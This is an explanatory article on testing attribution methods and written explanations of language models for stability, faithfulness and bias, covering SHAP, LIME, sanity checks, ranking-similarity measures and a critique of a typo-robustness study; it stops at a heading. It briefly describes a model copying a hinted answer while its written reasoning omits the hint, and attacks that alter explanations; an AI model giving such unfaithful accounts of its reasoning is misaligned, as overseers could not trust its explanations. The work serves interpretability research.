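# Testing explanations of language models for robustness, consistency and sensitivity to bias

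## What is being tested, and what a stable explanation can prove

A language model takes in text and outputs a label, a score or more text. An explanation is any account of why the model gave that output. Developers use explanations to find faults in models, auditors use them to check decisions, and some laws require them. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that those reasons must reflect the real basis of the decision.

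Nobody has a readable record of a language model's computation, so researchers can't check an explanation against it directly. Instead, they change something, such as a word in the input, and see whether the explanation changes when it should and stays the same when it should.

The running example is a company that uses a language model to sort complaints. A customer writes "I was charged twice on my bill and want a refund", and the model returns the label "billing" with a confidence of 0.9.

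### Word scores

An attribution gives each input word a score for its influence on the output. The simplest method deletes one word, runs the model again and records how far the confidence falls. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, use this leave-one-out method on models whose insides they treat as out of reach. For a word w in a text x with predicted label y, the score is

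P(y | x) − P(y | x without w).

A text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model, so the complaint above takes 12.

Suppose a message contains "charged", "bill" and "refund", and the model gives "billing" a confidence of 0.6 if either "charged" or "bill" appears, plus 0.3 if "refund" appears. Deleting "refund" lowers the confidence by 0.3. Deleting only "charged" or only "bill" changes nothing, because the other word is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both words a score of zero, although together they account for two thirds of the confidence.

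*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which deals with this by borrowing the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP starts with no words, adds them one at a time, measures how much each raises the output, and averages over every possible order. "Charged" adds 0.6 when it comes before "bill" and nothing when it comes after, so it averages 0.3. "Bill" and "refund" also get 0.3 each, and the three add up to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee showed that only these values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the difference between the output and a base value; an absent word gets zero; and a word's score never falls when its contribution rises. The computation grows quickly with the number of words, since eleven words have 2,048 subsets and fifty have more than a quadrillion, so in practice SHAP programs estimate the average from a sample.

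*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many versions of a text with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum of words to the results, counting versions close to the original more heavily and keeping only a handful of words. The fit holds only for texts close to the original, but it can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. Because LIME removes words at random, a second run on the same text can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty.

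Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how much the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. One variant multiplies the gradient by the input. Another, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input to the real one.

The methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It traces much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a word to be absent and what baseline the method compares against. In the complaint example, leave-one-out ranks "refund" alone at the top, while SHAP ties it with two other words. Neither is wrong,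 because leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting a single word, while SHAP averages a word's effect over many partial texts.

### Explanations in words

A model can also write its own reasons for an answer, called a self-explanation. If asked why it chose "billing", it might write "The customer reports a duplicate charge." Reasons written after the answer cannot have caused it. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so it can affect the answer because those steps are already in the model's input. Experiments are needed to determine whether they did so in a given case.

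The remaining kind of explanation describes a part of the model. Researchers train a small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that recur across many texts. A second language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of it, such as "duplicate payments". To score the description, researchers check whether a language model can use it to pick out the passages that activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) follows this procedure. The description covers one component across many inputs, so it does not by itself explain why this complaint went to billing.

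### The common form of a test

Nearly every test in this field compares the explanations for an input x and a changed input x′. An explainer, the method that produces explanations, gives E(x) and E(x′), and a measure d gives the size of the difference, d(E(x), E(x′)). Choosing d is a separate problem. The test also sets a condition on which pairs count. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, report one result for all pairs and another for the pairs where the predicted label stayed the same. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form when the input stays fixed and the model changes through retraining, or when the data drift over time.

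The condition decides what the test should expect, as the complaint shows.

| Change | Model's response | Expected explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None; the same text goes through again | Same label and confidence | Same |
| "charged" becomes "chrged" | Same label and confidence | Same, apart from the spelling |
| "charged" becomes "chrged" | Label changes to "other" | Different |
| Added line: "My neighbour thinks it's a technical fault" | Label changes to "technical" | Different, and it cites the added line |

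The misspelling is a perturbation, a controlled change to the input. The less an explanation changes under perturbations that should not matter, the more stable it is. The neighbour's opinion is a cue, a feature that pushes the model toward a particular answer.

The two misspelling rows differ only in what the model did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) warns that language models can react to spacing, capital letters and punctuation, so an edit that people tend to call harmless because it preserves the meaning, such as removing a comma, may still change the output. It also stresses that the same model can give different outputs and different self-explanations when it processes the same input twice. Any test of an edit therefore needs a measure of baseline variation, which is how much the results differ when nothing meaningful has changed. If two runs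 on the identical complaint already disagree about the top word in one case out of five, the same rate of disagreement after adding a typo is no evidence that the typo had an effect.

An unchanged label also doesn't guarantee that the model is responding the same way. Its confidence might fall from 0.9 to 0.55 while the label stays "billing", and a good explanation could then reasonably change.

### Faithful and plausible

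An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output. "The customer reports a duplicate charge" is plausible, but under the crude rule above it is not faithful, because the word "twice" had no effect and a customer who wrote "thanks for explaining my bill" would also have been sent to billing. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. They add that plausibility depends on the reader, since a doctor may spot the flaws in a diagnosis that impresses a patient.

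*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness into four requirements. Its example is a model that calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model finds the hypotenuse, 13 cm, with the Pythagorean theorem and adds the sides to get 30 cm.

*Causal relevance* means that each step matters to the answer. If someone could replace a step with its negation and the model still answered 30, that step didn't affect the answer. *Causal dependence* means that the answer comes from the stated reasoning. If the prompt includes a false hint that the sides sum to 32, a model may copy the 32 without mentioning the hint, in which case its written steps are not the reason for its answer. *Completeness* means that the explanation includes every critical cause, though it need not include every internal computation. *Soundness* means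 that the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning, such as those of logic or law.

The last requirement, soundness, fits poorly with the others. Barez and colleagues grant that it is not strict, because a model can itself reason badly, yet they call the four requirements jointly necessary. Soundness seems unnecessary for the narrower question of whether an explanation matches the model, because an explanation can accurately report bad reasoning.

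Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and ran to at least eight pages. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade how far each paper relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's reasoning. In 18.6% of the papers, part of the method depended on the chain of thought being faithful, and in another 3.1% a safety or deployment argument did. The central claims of these 21.7% would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37).

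The overall figure is probably too high. A person graded 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's grades, and the two sets of grades were within one level of each other 80% of the time. But GPT-4o put ten papers in the top two levels that the person graded lower. If the sample resembled the whole, those ten were nearly half of the papers GPT-4o put in those levels. Most of the ten used chains of thought inside a method without making explicit claims about interpretability. Even if the true figure is half the estimate, roughly one paper in ten would rest on an assumption that needed testing.

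Agreeing on a definition of faithfulness does not settle how to measure it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these are sufficiency, which keeps only the words an explanation selects and measures how much confidence remains, and comprehensiveness, which deletes those words and measures how much confidence is lost. In the complaint example, one explanation might select "charged" and another "refund". Keeping only "charged" preserves 0.6 and keeping only "refund" preserves 0.3, so sufficiency ranks "charged" higher. Deleting "charged" removes nothing and deleting "refund" removes 0.3, so comprehensiveness ranks "refund" higher. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who picks a measure has to justify the choice by its intended use. A manager asking which words would have been enough to send the complaint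 to billing needs sufficiency, while one asking which words were necessary for the label needs comprehensiveness.

### Why stability is not faithfulness

An explainer that returned "charged, bill, refund" for every complaint the company receives would give the same explanation after typos, reruns or retraining. The difference d(E(x), E(x′)) would be zero for any x and x′. The explanation happens to be right for the running example, but it carries no information about the model because the explainer never uses the model.

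In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) formalize this by defining max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation that any input within a small distance of x can cause. They observe that the best explanation by that standard is a "vacuous constant explanation". They therefore measure stability together with fit, meaning how well the scores predict the change in output when the input changes substantially. In most of their experiments, smoothing an explanation by averaging it over nearby inputs improved both. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that such smoothing can also drastically reduce faithfulness. The two findings are compatible because Yeh and colleagues claim the benefit only for restrained smoothing, and smoothing without limit produces a constant explanation.

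Instability can mislead in the other direction. Sengupta and colleagues call an explainer locally faithful if, near x, its explanations move at least in proportion to the model's output:

d(E(x), E(x′)) ≥ c · |f(x) − f(x′)|, for some constant c > 0.

If the model's output jumps by a fixed amount under arbitrarily small changes to the input, the inequality implies that the explanation must jump too, so it cannot be stable there. The inequality also applies to typos, even though text has no arbitrarily small edits. If one swapped letter drops the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, an explanation that does not change does not fully account for the drop.

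However, this condition is weak. An explainer that always gives the whole confidence score to the first word of the complaint satisfies it with c = 1, but is useless for finding out which words mattered.

So a stable explanation proves very little on its own. An unstable one can prove more if there is good reason to think the model did the same thing both times, because two different accounts of one computation cannot both be complete and correct. They may still both be partly right. If the explanation from one run is "charged" and the next is "bill", each gives a word that was enough for the 0.6 but omits the other.

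### Scrambling the model's weights

A direct way to test whether an explanation depends on the model is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using image classifiers and explanations that highlight pixels. They randomised the learned weights layer by layer, from the output down, and compared the new explanation with the original at each stage. In a second test they shuffled the training labels, trained a new model until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its explanations with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

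Plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible through several stages of scrambling, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its correlation with the original almost immediately. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken the scrambled model's explanation for a real one.

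The check's results depend on the task and on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed on those tasks. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the check but omits one common measure of image similarity, citing evidence that such scores can stay high because the structure of the input survives the scrambling.

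Failing the check is more informative than passing it, because an explainer that seeded a random-number generator with the model's weights and printed the output would pass every time.

The same idea applies to descriptions of internal features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, against randomised versions, and the descriptions scored similarly in both. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) instead gave each feature a description written for another, and the scores fell almost to chance. A good score can therefore show that a description fits its own feature without showing that the feature reflects anything the model learned.

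## Measuring how much two explanations differ

The choice of d, the measure of how far two explanations differ, can determine a test's result. Suppose a customer writes "My order came late and broken, the courier was rude and I want a refund", and an explainer ranks the five most influential words as refund, late, broken, order, rude. Misspelling "came" changes the ranking to late, refund, broken, courier, rude. The first two words have swapped places, and "courier" has replaced "order" in fourth place.

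### Ranked words

The simplest measure records whether the top word changed. Over N texts, the flip rate is

FR = (1/N) · Σ 1[top(xᵢ) ≠ top(x′ᵢ)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues use it because many interfaces highlight the most important word, and an auditor can easily check it. In the example the top word flips from "refund" to "late". The flip counts the same whether the two words were nearly tied or far apart.

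Zhang and colleagues' formula identifies the top word by its position in the text. Deleting "twice" from "I was charged twice on my bill and want a refund" moves "refund" from position 11 to 10. Taken literally, the formula counts this as a flip even if "refund" is still the top word. A test that deletes or reorders words has to compare the words themselves instead of their positions.

The Jaccard index divides the number of words that two lists share by the number of different words in both together:

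J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The two explanations in the example have the same top three words, so the Jaccard index for the top three is 1. Their top-five lists share four of six distinct words, which gives 0.67. The index ignores order. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, object that any such measure treats two top-ten lists as very close even if one is the reverse of the other.

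Two older measures compare the order of the words in the two lists. Kendall's tau, in its distance form, counts the pairs of words that appear in opposite orders. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word moves, Σ |a(i) − b(i)|, where a(i) and b(i) are the ranks of word i in the two lists. Both assume that the lists contain the same words, so Fagin and colleagues extended them by treating a missing word as ranked below every listed one.

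Four pairs of words then conflict in the example. "Refund" and "late" swap places. "Order" ranks above "rude" in the first list but is missing from the second, and "courier" ranks above "rude" in the second but is missing from the first. "Order" and "courier" also conflict, because "order" appears only in the first list and "courier" only in the second. Two five-word lists with nothing in common would have 25 such conflicts, so the similarity is 1 − 4/25 = 0.84. The footrule puts missing words in sixth place. "Refund" and "late" move one place each and "order" and "courier" move two each, for a total of 6 out of a possible 30, so the similarity is 1 − 6/30 = 0.80.

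In these forms, a swap at the bottom of the list costs as much as one at the top. Kumar and Vassilvitskii, in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, add weights for position and importance to both measures. Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, has such a weighting built in. At each depth d it takes the share of the top d words that both lists contain, A_d, and averages these shares with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step. For lists of k words, normalised so that identical lists score 1,

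RBO = Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A_d / Σ pᵈ⁻¹, with both sums running from d = 1 to k.

The shares in the example are 0, 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5. With p = 0.9 the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66, and the score is 2.78/4.10 = 0.68. A smaller p puts more weight on the top word.

| Measure | Similarity of the two lists |
|---|---|
| Same top word | 0 |
| Jaccard, top three | 1 |
| Jaccard, top five | 0.67 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.84 |
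| Spearman's footrule | 0.80 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.68 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.46 |

So one typo changed the explanation completely or not at all, depending on the measure. It is reasonable to choose a measure based on what the reader of the explanation sees. If the company's screen highlights three words without ranking them, the top-three Jaccard index reflects what its staff would notice, and if the screen shows one word, the flip rate does.

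RBO scores from different papers may not be comparable even when p is the same. The original definition sums over infinitely long lists. Corsi and Urbano (2024) note in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that researchers usually report an extrapolated score, which assumes that the agreement at the last known depth continues indefinitely. The extrapolated score here would be 0.75. Cutting the original sum off after five words, with no correction, gives 0.28, but two identical lists would score only 0.41 by the same method.

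Comparing rankings also requires a rule for ties. Under the crude billing rule from the previous section, leave-one-out gives ten of the eleven words in "I was charged twice on my bill and want a refund" a score of zero, so four places in a top-five list go to words with no measured influence. If the program breaks ties from left to right, those places always go to "I", "was", "charged" and "twice", and the explanation looks more stable than it is. Corsi and Urbano found that breaking ties by document number similarly inflated agreement between search-engine rankings. One of their remedies is to average the agreement over every possible order of the tied items.

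### When the edit replaces a word

Suppose the edit changes "refund" to "repayment" and the explainer returns repayment, late, broken, order, rude. "Repayment" takes the rank "refund" had, and the other words keep theirs, but the RBO with p = 0.9 is only 0.50, lower than for the real reordering above. Burger, Chen and Le (2023) point out in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* that the new explanation can't contain a word the edit removed from the text. Plain overlap therefore counts a harmless swap as instability.

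Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, give partial credit for synonyms. Each edit replaces one word with one other, so the program knows which new word M(a) corresponds to each old word a. A function Syn scores each pair from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical words, and the weighted Jaccard index is

J_W(A, B) = Σ Syn(a, M(a)) / |A ∪ B|.

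If Syn(refund, repayment) is 0.9, the top-five score rises from 4/6 = 0.67 to 4.9/6 = 0.82. The denominator still counts "refund" and "repayment" separately, so even a perfect synonym would raise the score only to 5/6 = 0.83. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) presents a correction that counts each matched pair once, which gives 4.9/5 = 0.98.

Burger tested the weighting on attacks against LIME. The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model, and the texts were tweets averaging 11 words and descriptions of medical symptoms averaging 29. Each attack replaced words with near-synonyms while keeping the predicted label, and counted as successful if the similarity between the old and new explanations fell below a threshold. For each combination of measure and threshold, 50 texts were attacked. The table gives the success rates for a threshold of 50%, before and after the weighting.

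| Measure | Tweets | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 88% → 0% | 98% → 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% → 2% | 92% → 0% |
| "Kendall's tau" | 100% → 86% | 100% → 96% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 40% → 40% | 24% → 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 28% → 14% | 20% → 12% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 7% → 0% | 8% → 0% |

Even before the weighting, the same explainer looks almost perfectly robust under one measure and very fragile under another. Each attack also used its measure to guide the search, so the rows differ in the edits as well as in the scoring. Burger, Walter and Le (2024) show the effect of scoring alone in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*. They changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's description of heartburn, then compared the explanations from before and after the edit using nine measures. The similarity scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.90.

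The 0.10 came from the measure that these papers call Kendall's tau, but their formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. In the courier complaint, three of five positions differ, so the formula gives a similarity of 0.40, while the proper version gives 0.84. Moving the last word of a five-word list to the top changes every position and lowers the formula's score to zero, although it reverses only four of the ten pairs of words. The near-perfect success rates in that row are therefore poor evidence about the real Kendall's tau.

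The large falls in the Jaccard row also need careful interpretation. The attack stopped once similarity fell below the threshold, so its successes lay just below it. On the symptom texts, their average Jaccard similarity was 0.47. Weighting raised it to 0.57, which was enough to cut the success rate from 98% to 8%. Burger applied the weighting only after the attacks had finished, because repeating them would have taken over a month of computing, and argues that this understates the benefit of weighting. It could equally overstate the benefit, because an attack that targeted the weighted score would have kept replacing words.

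The source of the synonym scores also affects the results. Burger's main experiments took them from GloVe, which represents words as lists of numbers and gives even unrelated words some similarity. Averaged over four thresholds, the Jaccard success rate on tweets fell from 54% to 1% with GloVe, but only to 34% with WordNet, a thesaurus in which two words either are synonyms or are not. This gap makes it hard to accept, for the Jaccard index, Burger's view that the choice of source is unimportant. The weighted footrule is also flawed, because a replacement that keeps the old word's rank adds nothing to the measured difference, however poor a synonym it is. It is safest to report both scores, with a list of the word pairs that received credit.

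### Written explanations

Two self-explanations can give the same reason in different words, so counting shared words is a poor way to measure how much they differ. Researchers can instead use an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compare the lists by their cosine, u · v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), several models justified their ratings of the same texts. Depending on what they rated, the average cosine between two models' justifications ranged from 0.41 to 0.73, while the average Jaccard index of their words ranged from 0.15 to 0.31.

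Cosine similarity mostly measures whether two texts are about the same thing. "I chose billing because the customer disputes the charge" and "I chose billing because the customer accepts the charge" share a subject and nearly all their words, but they give opposite reasons. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a sentence about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available", had a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces part of the problem to the field's standard definition of similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

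BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares two texts by representing each word, or piece of a word, as numbers that depend on its context and matching it with the words of the other text. Across 363 translation and image-captioning systems, its scores agreed with human judgements better than earlier measures did. But it still has the problem with negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reports that BERTScore stayed high in a test on 20 pairs of equivalent and negated sentences. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, planted errors in texts and found that BERTScore also handled cut-off summaries badly, which matters if an explanation loses its last reason.

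BERTScores can also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), most of the methods built on the BART model scored about 0.909 for similarity to human explanations. A score of 0.9 can therefore be ordinary, and a difference in the third decimal place is hard to interpret.

An inference model deals with contradiction directly. It takes two sentences and estimates the probability that one contradicts the other. *BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark for bioengineering, combines the two approaches in the score

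F1 × (1 − contradiction),

where F1 measures how well the sentences of each text cover those of the other, using cosines, and the second factor uses the average contradiction probability over matched sentences. If the two billing explanations above have an F1 of 0.9 and a contradiction probability of 0.95, the score drops to 0.045.

Averaging weakens the effect of a contradiction in longer texts. If one sentence in five contradicts its paired sentence with probability 0.95 and the other four each have a probability of 0.02, the average is 0.21 and the score is still 0.71. A test of explanations should probably use the largest contradiction probability, or at least report it. Measuring contradiction also misses a change of reason that involves no conflict. "The customer was charged twice" and "The customer wants a refund" can both be true, but they give different reasons why the model chose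 billing.

A language model can judge whether two texts give the same reason. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether pairs of solutions to competition mathematics problems used the same approach. It agreed with the ranking by cosine similarity of their embeddings on 83.9% of pairs. Among the pairs with high cosine similarity, it classified 22.8% as different. If those judgments were right, solutions can have similar embeddings even when they use different methods. The pairs came only from the top and bottom thirds of the cosine range, and agreement is likely to be lower in the middle third.

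Agreement between a judge and cosine similarity is limited evidence that either is right, because both could miss the same reversed reason. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared a judge with embeddings on medical questions. Answers that the judge marked correct had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with the reference, against 0.28 for those it marked wrong. When the task was to reconstruct the original question, the averages were closer, at 0.57 and 0.43. A better check is to test the judge on pairs whose correct verdict is known, such as an explanation with its paraphrase, or with a version that reverses one reason. Because the judge is a language model, its verdicts may also change when the texts are swapped or the comparison is rerun.

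### Baseline variation

Whichever measure a test uses, it should subtract the baseline variation, which comes from reruns or equivalent inputs, and report only the excess.

Let D(x, x′) be the average distance between an explanation of x and an explanation of x′, and D(x, x) the average distance between two separate runs on x. Then

excess = D(x, x′) − ½ [D(x, x) + D(x′, x′)].

The formula uses reruns of both versions because the edit might make the explainer noisier without changing its typical answer. Suppose the distance is 1 − RBO, and the explainer runs three times on the courier complaint and three times on the misspelt version. The three pairs of runs on the original differ by 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, an average of 0.20, and the pairs on the misspelt version average 0.24. The mean of these two averages is 0.22. If the nine pairs across versions average 0.32, the excess is 0.32 − 0.22 =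 0.10, so variation between reruns accounts for more than two thirds of the apparent effect.

The excess is also uncertain. Suppose the top word flips in 40 of 200 complaints between two reruns and in 52 of 200 after a typo. The excess is 6 percentage points, but if the two sets of flips are independent, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 14. Zhang and colleagues estimate such intervals by resampling their pairs of texts 10,000 times. For an excess, each text should be resampled together with its reruns.

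LIME's explanations can differ considerably even when the text and the classifier stay the same. In their 2023 study, Burger and colleagues varied only the number of samples LIME drew, from 1,000 to 7,000. The explanations were on average 82% similar to those from the default 5,000 samples for tweets, 84% for symptom descriptions and 71.5% for film reviews. If an attack is considered successful whenever similarity falls below 70%, that threshold is close to the variation LIME produces without any attack, as Burger and colleagues acknowledged in 2024.

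The 2023 study also reran LIME at a fixed setting. For film reviews classified by DistilBERT, 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five after a rerun, and 75% stayed after XAIFooler, an attack that picks edits to change the explanation. The attack therefore displaced 25% of the words, 8 percentage points more than the 17% displaced by a rerun alone.

Some explainers give the same result every time. Zhang and colleagues, for example, fix the random seeds and always take the model's most likely output, so reruns don't vary. The baseline then has to come from equivalent inputs, such as the same complaint with an extra space. Fixing the seed doesn't remove the noise from a method like LIME. If an edit changes the number of words, LIME deletes a different set of them even with the same seed, so the two explanations differ partly by chance.

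Comparing written explanations requires a separate baseline for each model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) took a chatbot's comment on one item and tested whether a similarity measure could find the comment on the same item in another set. A score of 1 means the right comment always ranked first. When the other set came from a second run of the same chatbot, scores averaged 0.92 to 0.95, depending on the measure. When it came from a different chatbot, they averaged 0.74 to 0.84. Mistral scored 0.88 against its own second run, while the other chatbots scored 0.96 or 0.97, so a pooled baseline would make Mistral look unusually sensitive to any edit.

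The baseline also depends on the measure, so a baseline measured in shared words can't be subtracted from a difference measured by cosine similarity. *EVADE* (2025) compared human explanations with explanations from several language models. With the exception of one model, the models' explanations varied more in wording than the human ones but less in meaning.

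## Word scores under typos, synonyms and paraphrases

A company that replaces an older text classifier with a large language model may want to know whether an explanation will highlight the same words when customers mistype or rephrase their text. Zhang and colleagues at Workday, a business-software company, tested this on two kinds of model. An encoder, such as BERT, reads the whole text at once, and a final layer turns the result into a label. A decoder, such as Llama, reads from left to right and predicts the next word. To get a label from a decoder, the researchers put the text into a fixed prompt and compared the probabilities of the possible labels.

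### The test

Zhang and colleagues took 200 texts from each of three collections: SST-2 (short excerpts from film reviews), AG News (news items on four topics) and IMDB (full film reviews). They made 18 edited versions of each text, using six kinds of edit at three severities, and ran leave-one-out on the original and on every edited version. With six models, that makes 64,800 comparisons.

Severity is the share of characters or words that the edit changes. It is set to 5, 10 or 20%, and the resulting count is rounded down. The complaint "I was charged twice on my bill and want a refund" has 48 characters and 11 words, so character edits change 2, 4 or 9 characters and word edits change 0, 1 or 2 words. At 20%, most of the words could contain a typo, which is much worse than ordinary typing. At 5%, a text of fewer than 20 words gets no word edits, so its explanation can't change. Translation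 into German and back has no severity setting, so its three versions may be the same edit counted three times.

The table gives the average flip rate, which is how often the top word changed. The paper has no separate rates for the character edits, so those two rows are estimates from the overall averages.

| Edit | Example | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring characters | "chagred" for "charged" | about 0.62 | about 0.15 |
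| Delete characters | "chrged" for "charged" | about 0.62 | about 0.15 |
| Delete words | "I was charged on my bill" | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Shuffle nearby words | "I charged was twice" | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Replace words with synonyms | "repayment" for "refund" | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Translate into German and back | "I was billed twice" | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The next table gives the results by model. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and top-five overlap is the Jaccard index of the five highest-scoring words.

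| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate, same label | Top-five overlap | Label unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 | 96.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 | 96.8% |
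| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 | 98.5% |

On average, decoders flipped 73% less often than encoders, and the largest decoder flipped 44% less often than the two smallest. The gap was widest in absolute terms on IMDB, where the average flip rate was about 0.60 for encoders and 0.16 for decoders. The proportional reduction was largest on AG News, at 83%, and the largest Llama flipped in only 3% of cases there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that decoders give steadier explanations and that larger decoders are steadier still. They recommend 70-billion-parameter models for audits, though these need 636 times as much computation as BERT. They also report that auditors of HR and finance systems objected to encoder explanations because correcting a typo changed the stated reason, but they don't say how often this happened.

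The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The 95% interval for BERT on IMDB, 0.574 to 0.607, is about as wide as 3,600 independent cases would give, but the cases come from only 200 texts. In the worst case, the margin would be about ±0.07. The gap between encoders and decoders is far larger than that, but the gap between the two Qwen models is not.

### Architecture, size and training

The decoders in this test have between 56 and 636 times as many parameters as the encoders. They are also several years newer and classify through a prompt instead of a dedicated final layer. Any of these differences could explain the result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated architecture from size, which would require testing smaller decoders or larger encoders, but they don't discuss the differences in training.

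*Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced pairs of encoders and decoders, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained using the same recipe. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with 1 billion. Running the leave-one-out test on these pairs would show whether architecture affects the explanations as well as accuracy.

The evidence on size is a little better, because the two Llama models belong to one family and the larger one had a lower flip rate on all three collections. For the Qwen models, doubling the size cut the flip rate on AG News from 0.127 to 0.051 but left it almost the same on SST-2 (0.148 and 0.146). Two pairs of models from 2024 are weak evidence for a general rule.

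It is also unclear whether the encoders were working classifiers. RoBERTa's label stayed the same in all 10,800 cases, to three decimal places, although some edits deleted a fifth of the words. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) added increasing noise to the inputs of a RoBERTa model that was 94.5% accurate on SST-2, and its accuracy fell steeply. An encoder with an untrained final layer could give almost every input the same label, and its word scores would mean very little. Zhang and colleagues report neither the encoders' accuracy nor how they trained the final layers, so readers can't rule this out.

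### Flips that the edit forces

If an edit deletes the top word, another word has to take its place. Randomly deleting 5, 10 or 20% of the words removes the top word in about 12% of cases on average, whatever the model. The flip rate for word deletion is 20% for decoders, not far above that minimum, and 83% for encoders. If the program compared words, these forced flips explain little of the gap between decoders and encoders.

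The published formula compares positions, however, and that makes forced flips much more common. Take a 40-word news item and delete four words at random. The top word keeps its position only if it survives and all four deleted words come after it. If the top word is equally likely to be anywhere in a text of n words, and the edit deletes m of them, the probability of this is

(n − m) / (n(m + 1)) = 36/200 = 18%.

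The other 82% of cases would count as flips even if the same word always stayed on top, which is very close to the encoders' 83%.

The synonym results also suggest that the program compared positions. When a synonym replaces the top word, the position stays the same, but a program that compared words would count a flip. Such flips would push the rate to around 10% or more, and both kinds of model stayed at 2 to 3%. Alternatively, the program may have found few suitable synonyms. The translation result is strange whether the program compared positions or words, because a rewritten sentence usually has different words in different places. Perhaps many texts came back from German unchanged. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much each edit changed the text.

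If the program did compare positions, the decoders' 20% is the puzzling figure. The program does the same arithmetic for every model, so the decoders' top words must usually have come before all the deleted words, near the start of the text.

### Ties in very confident models

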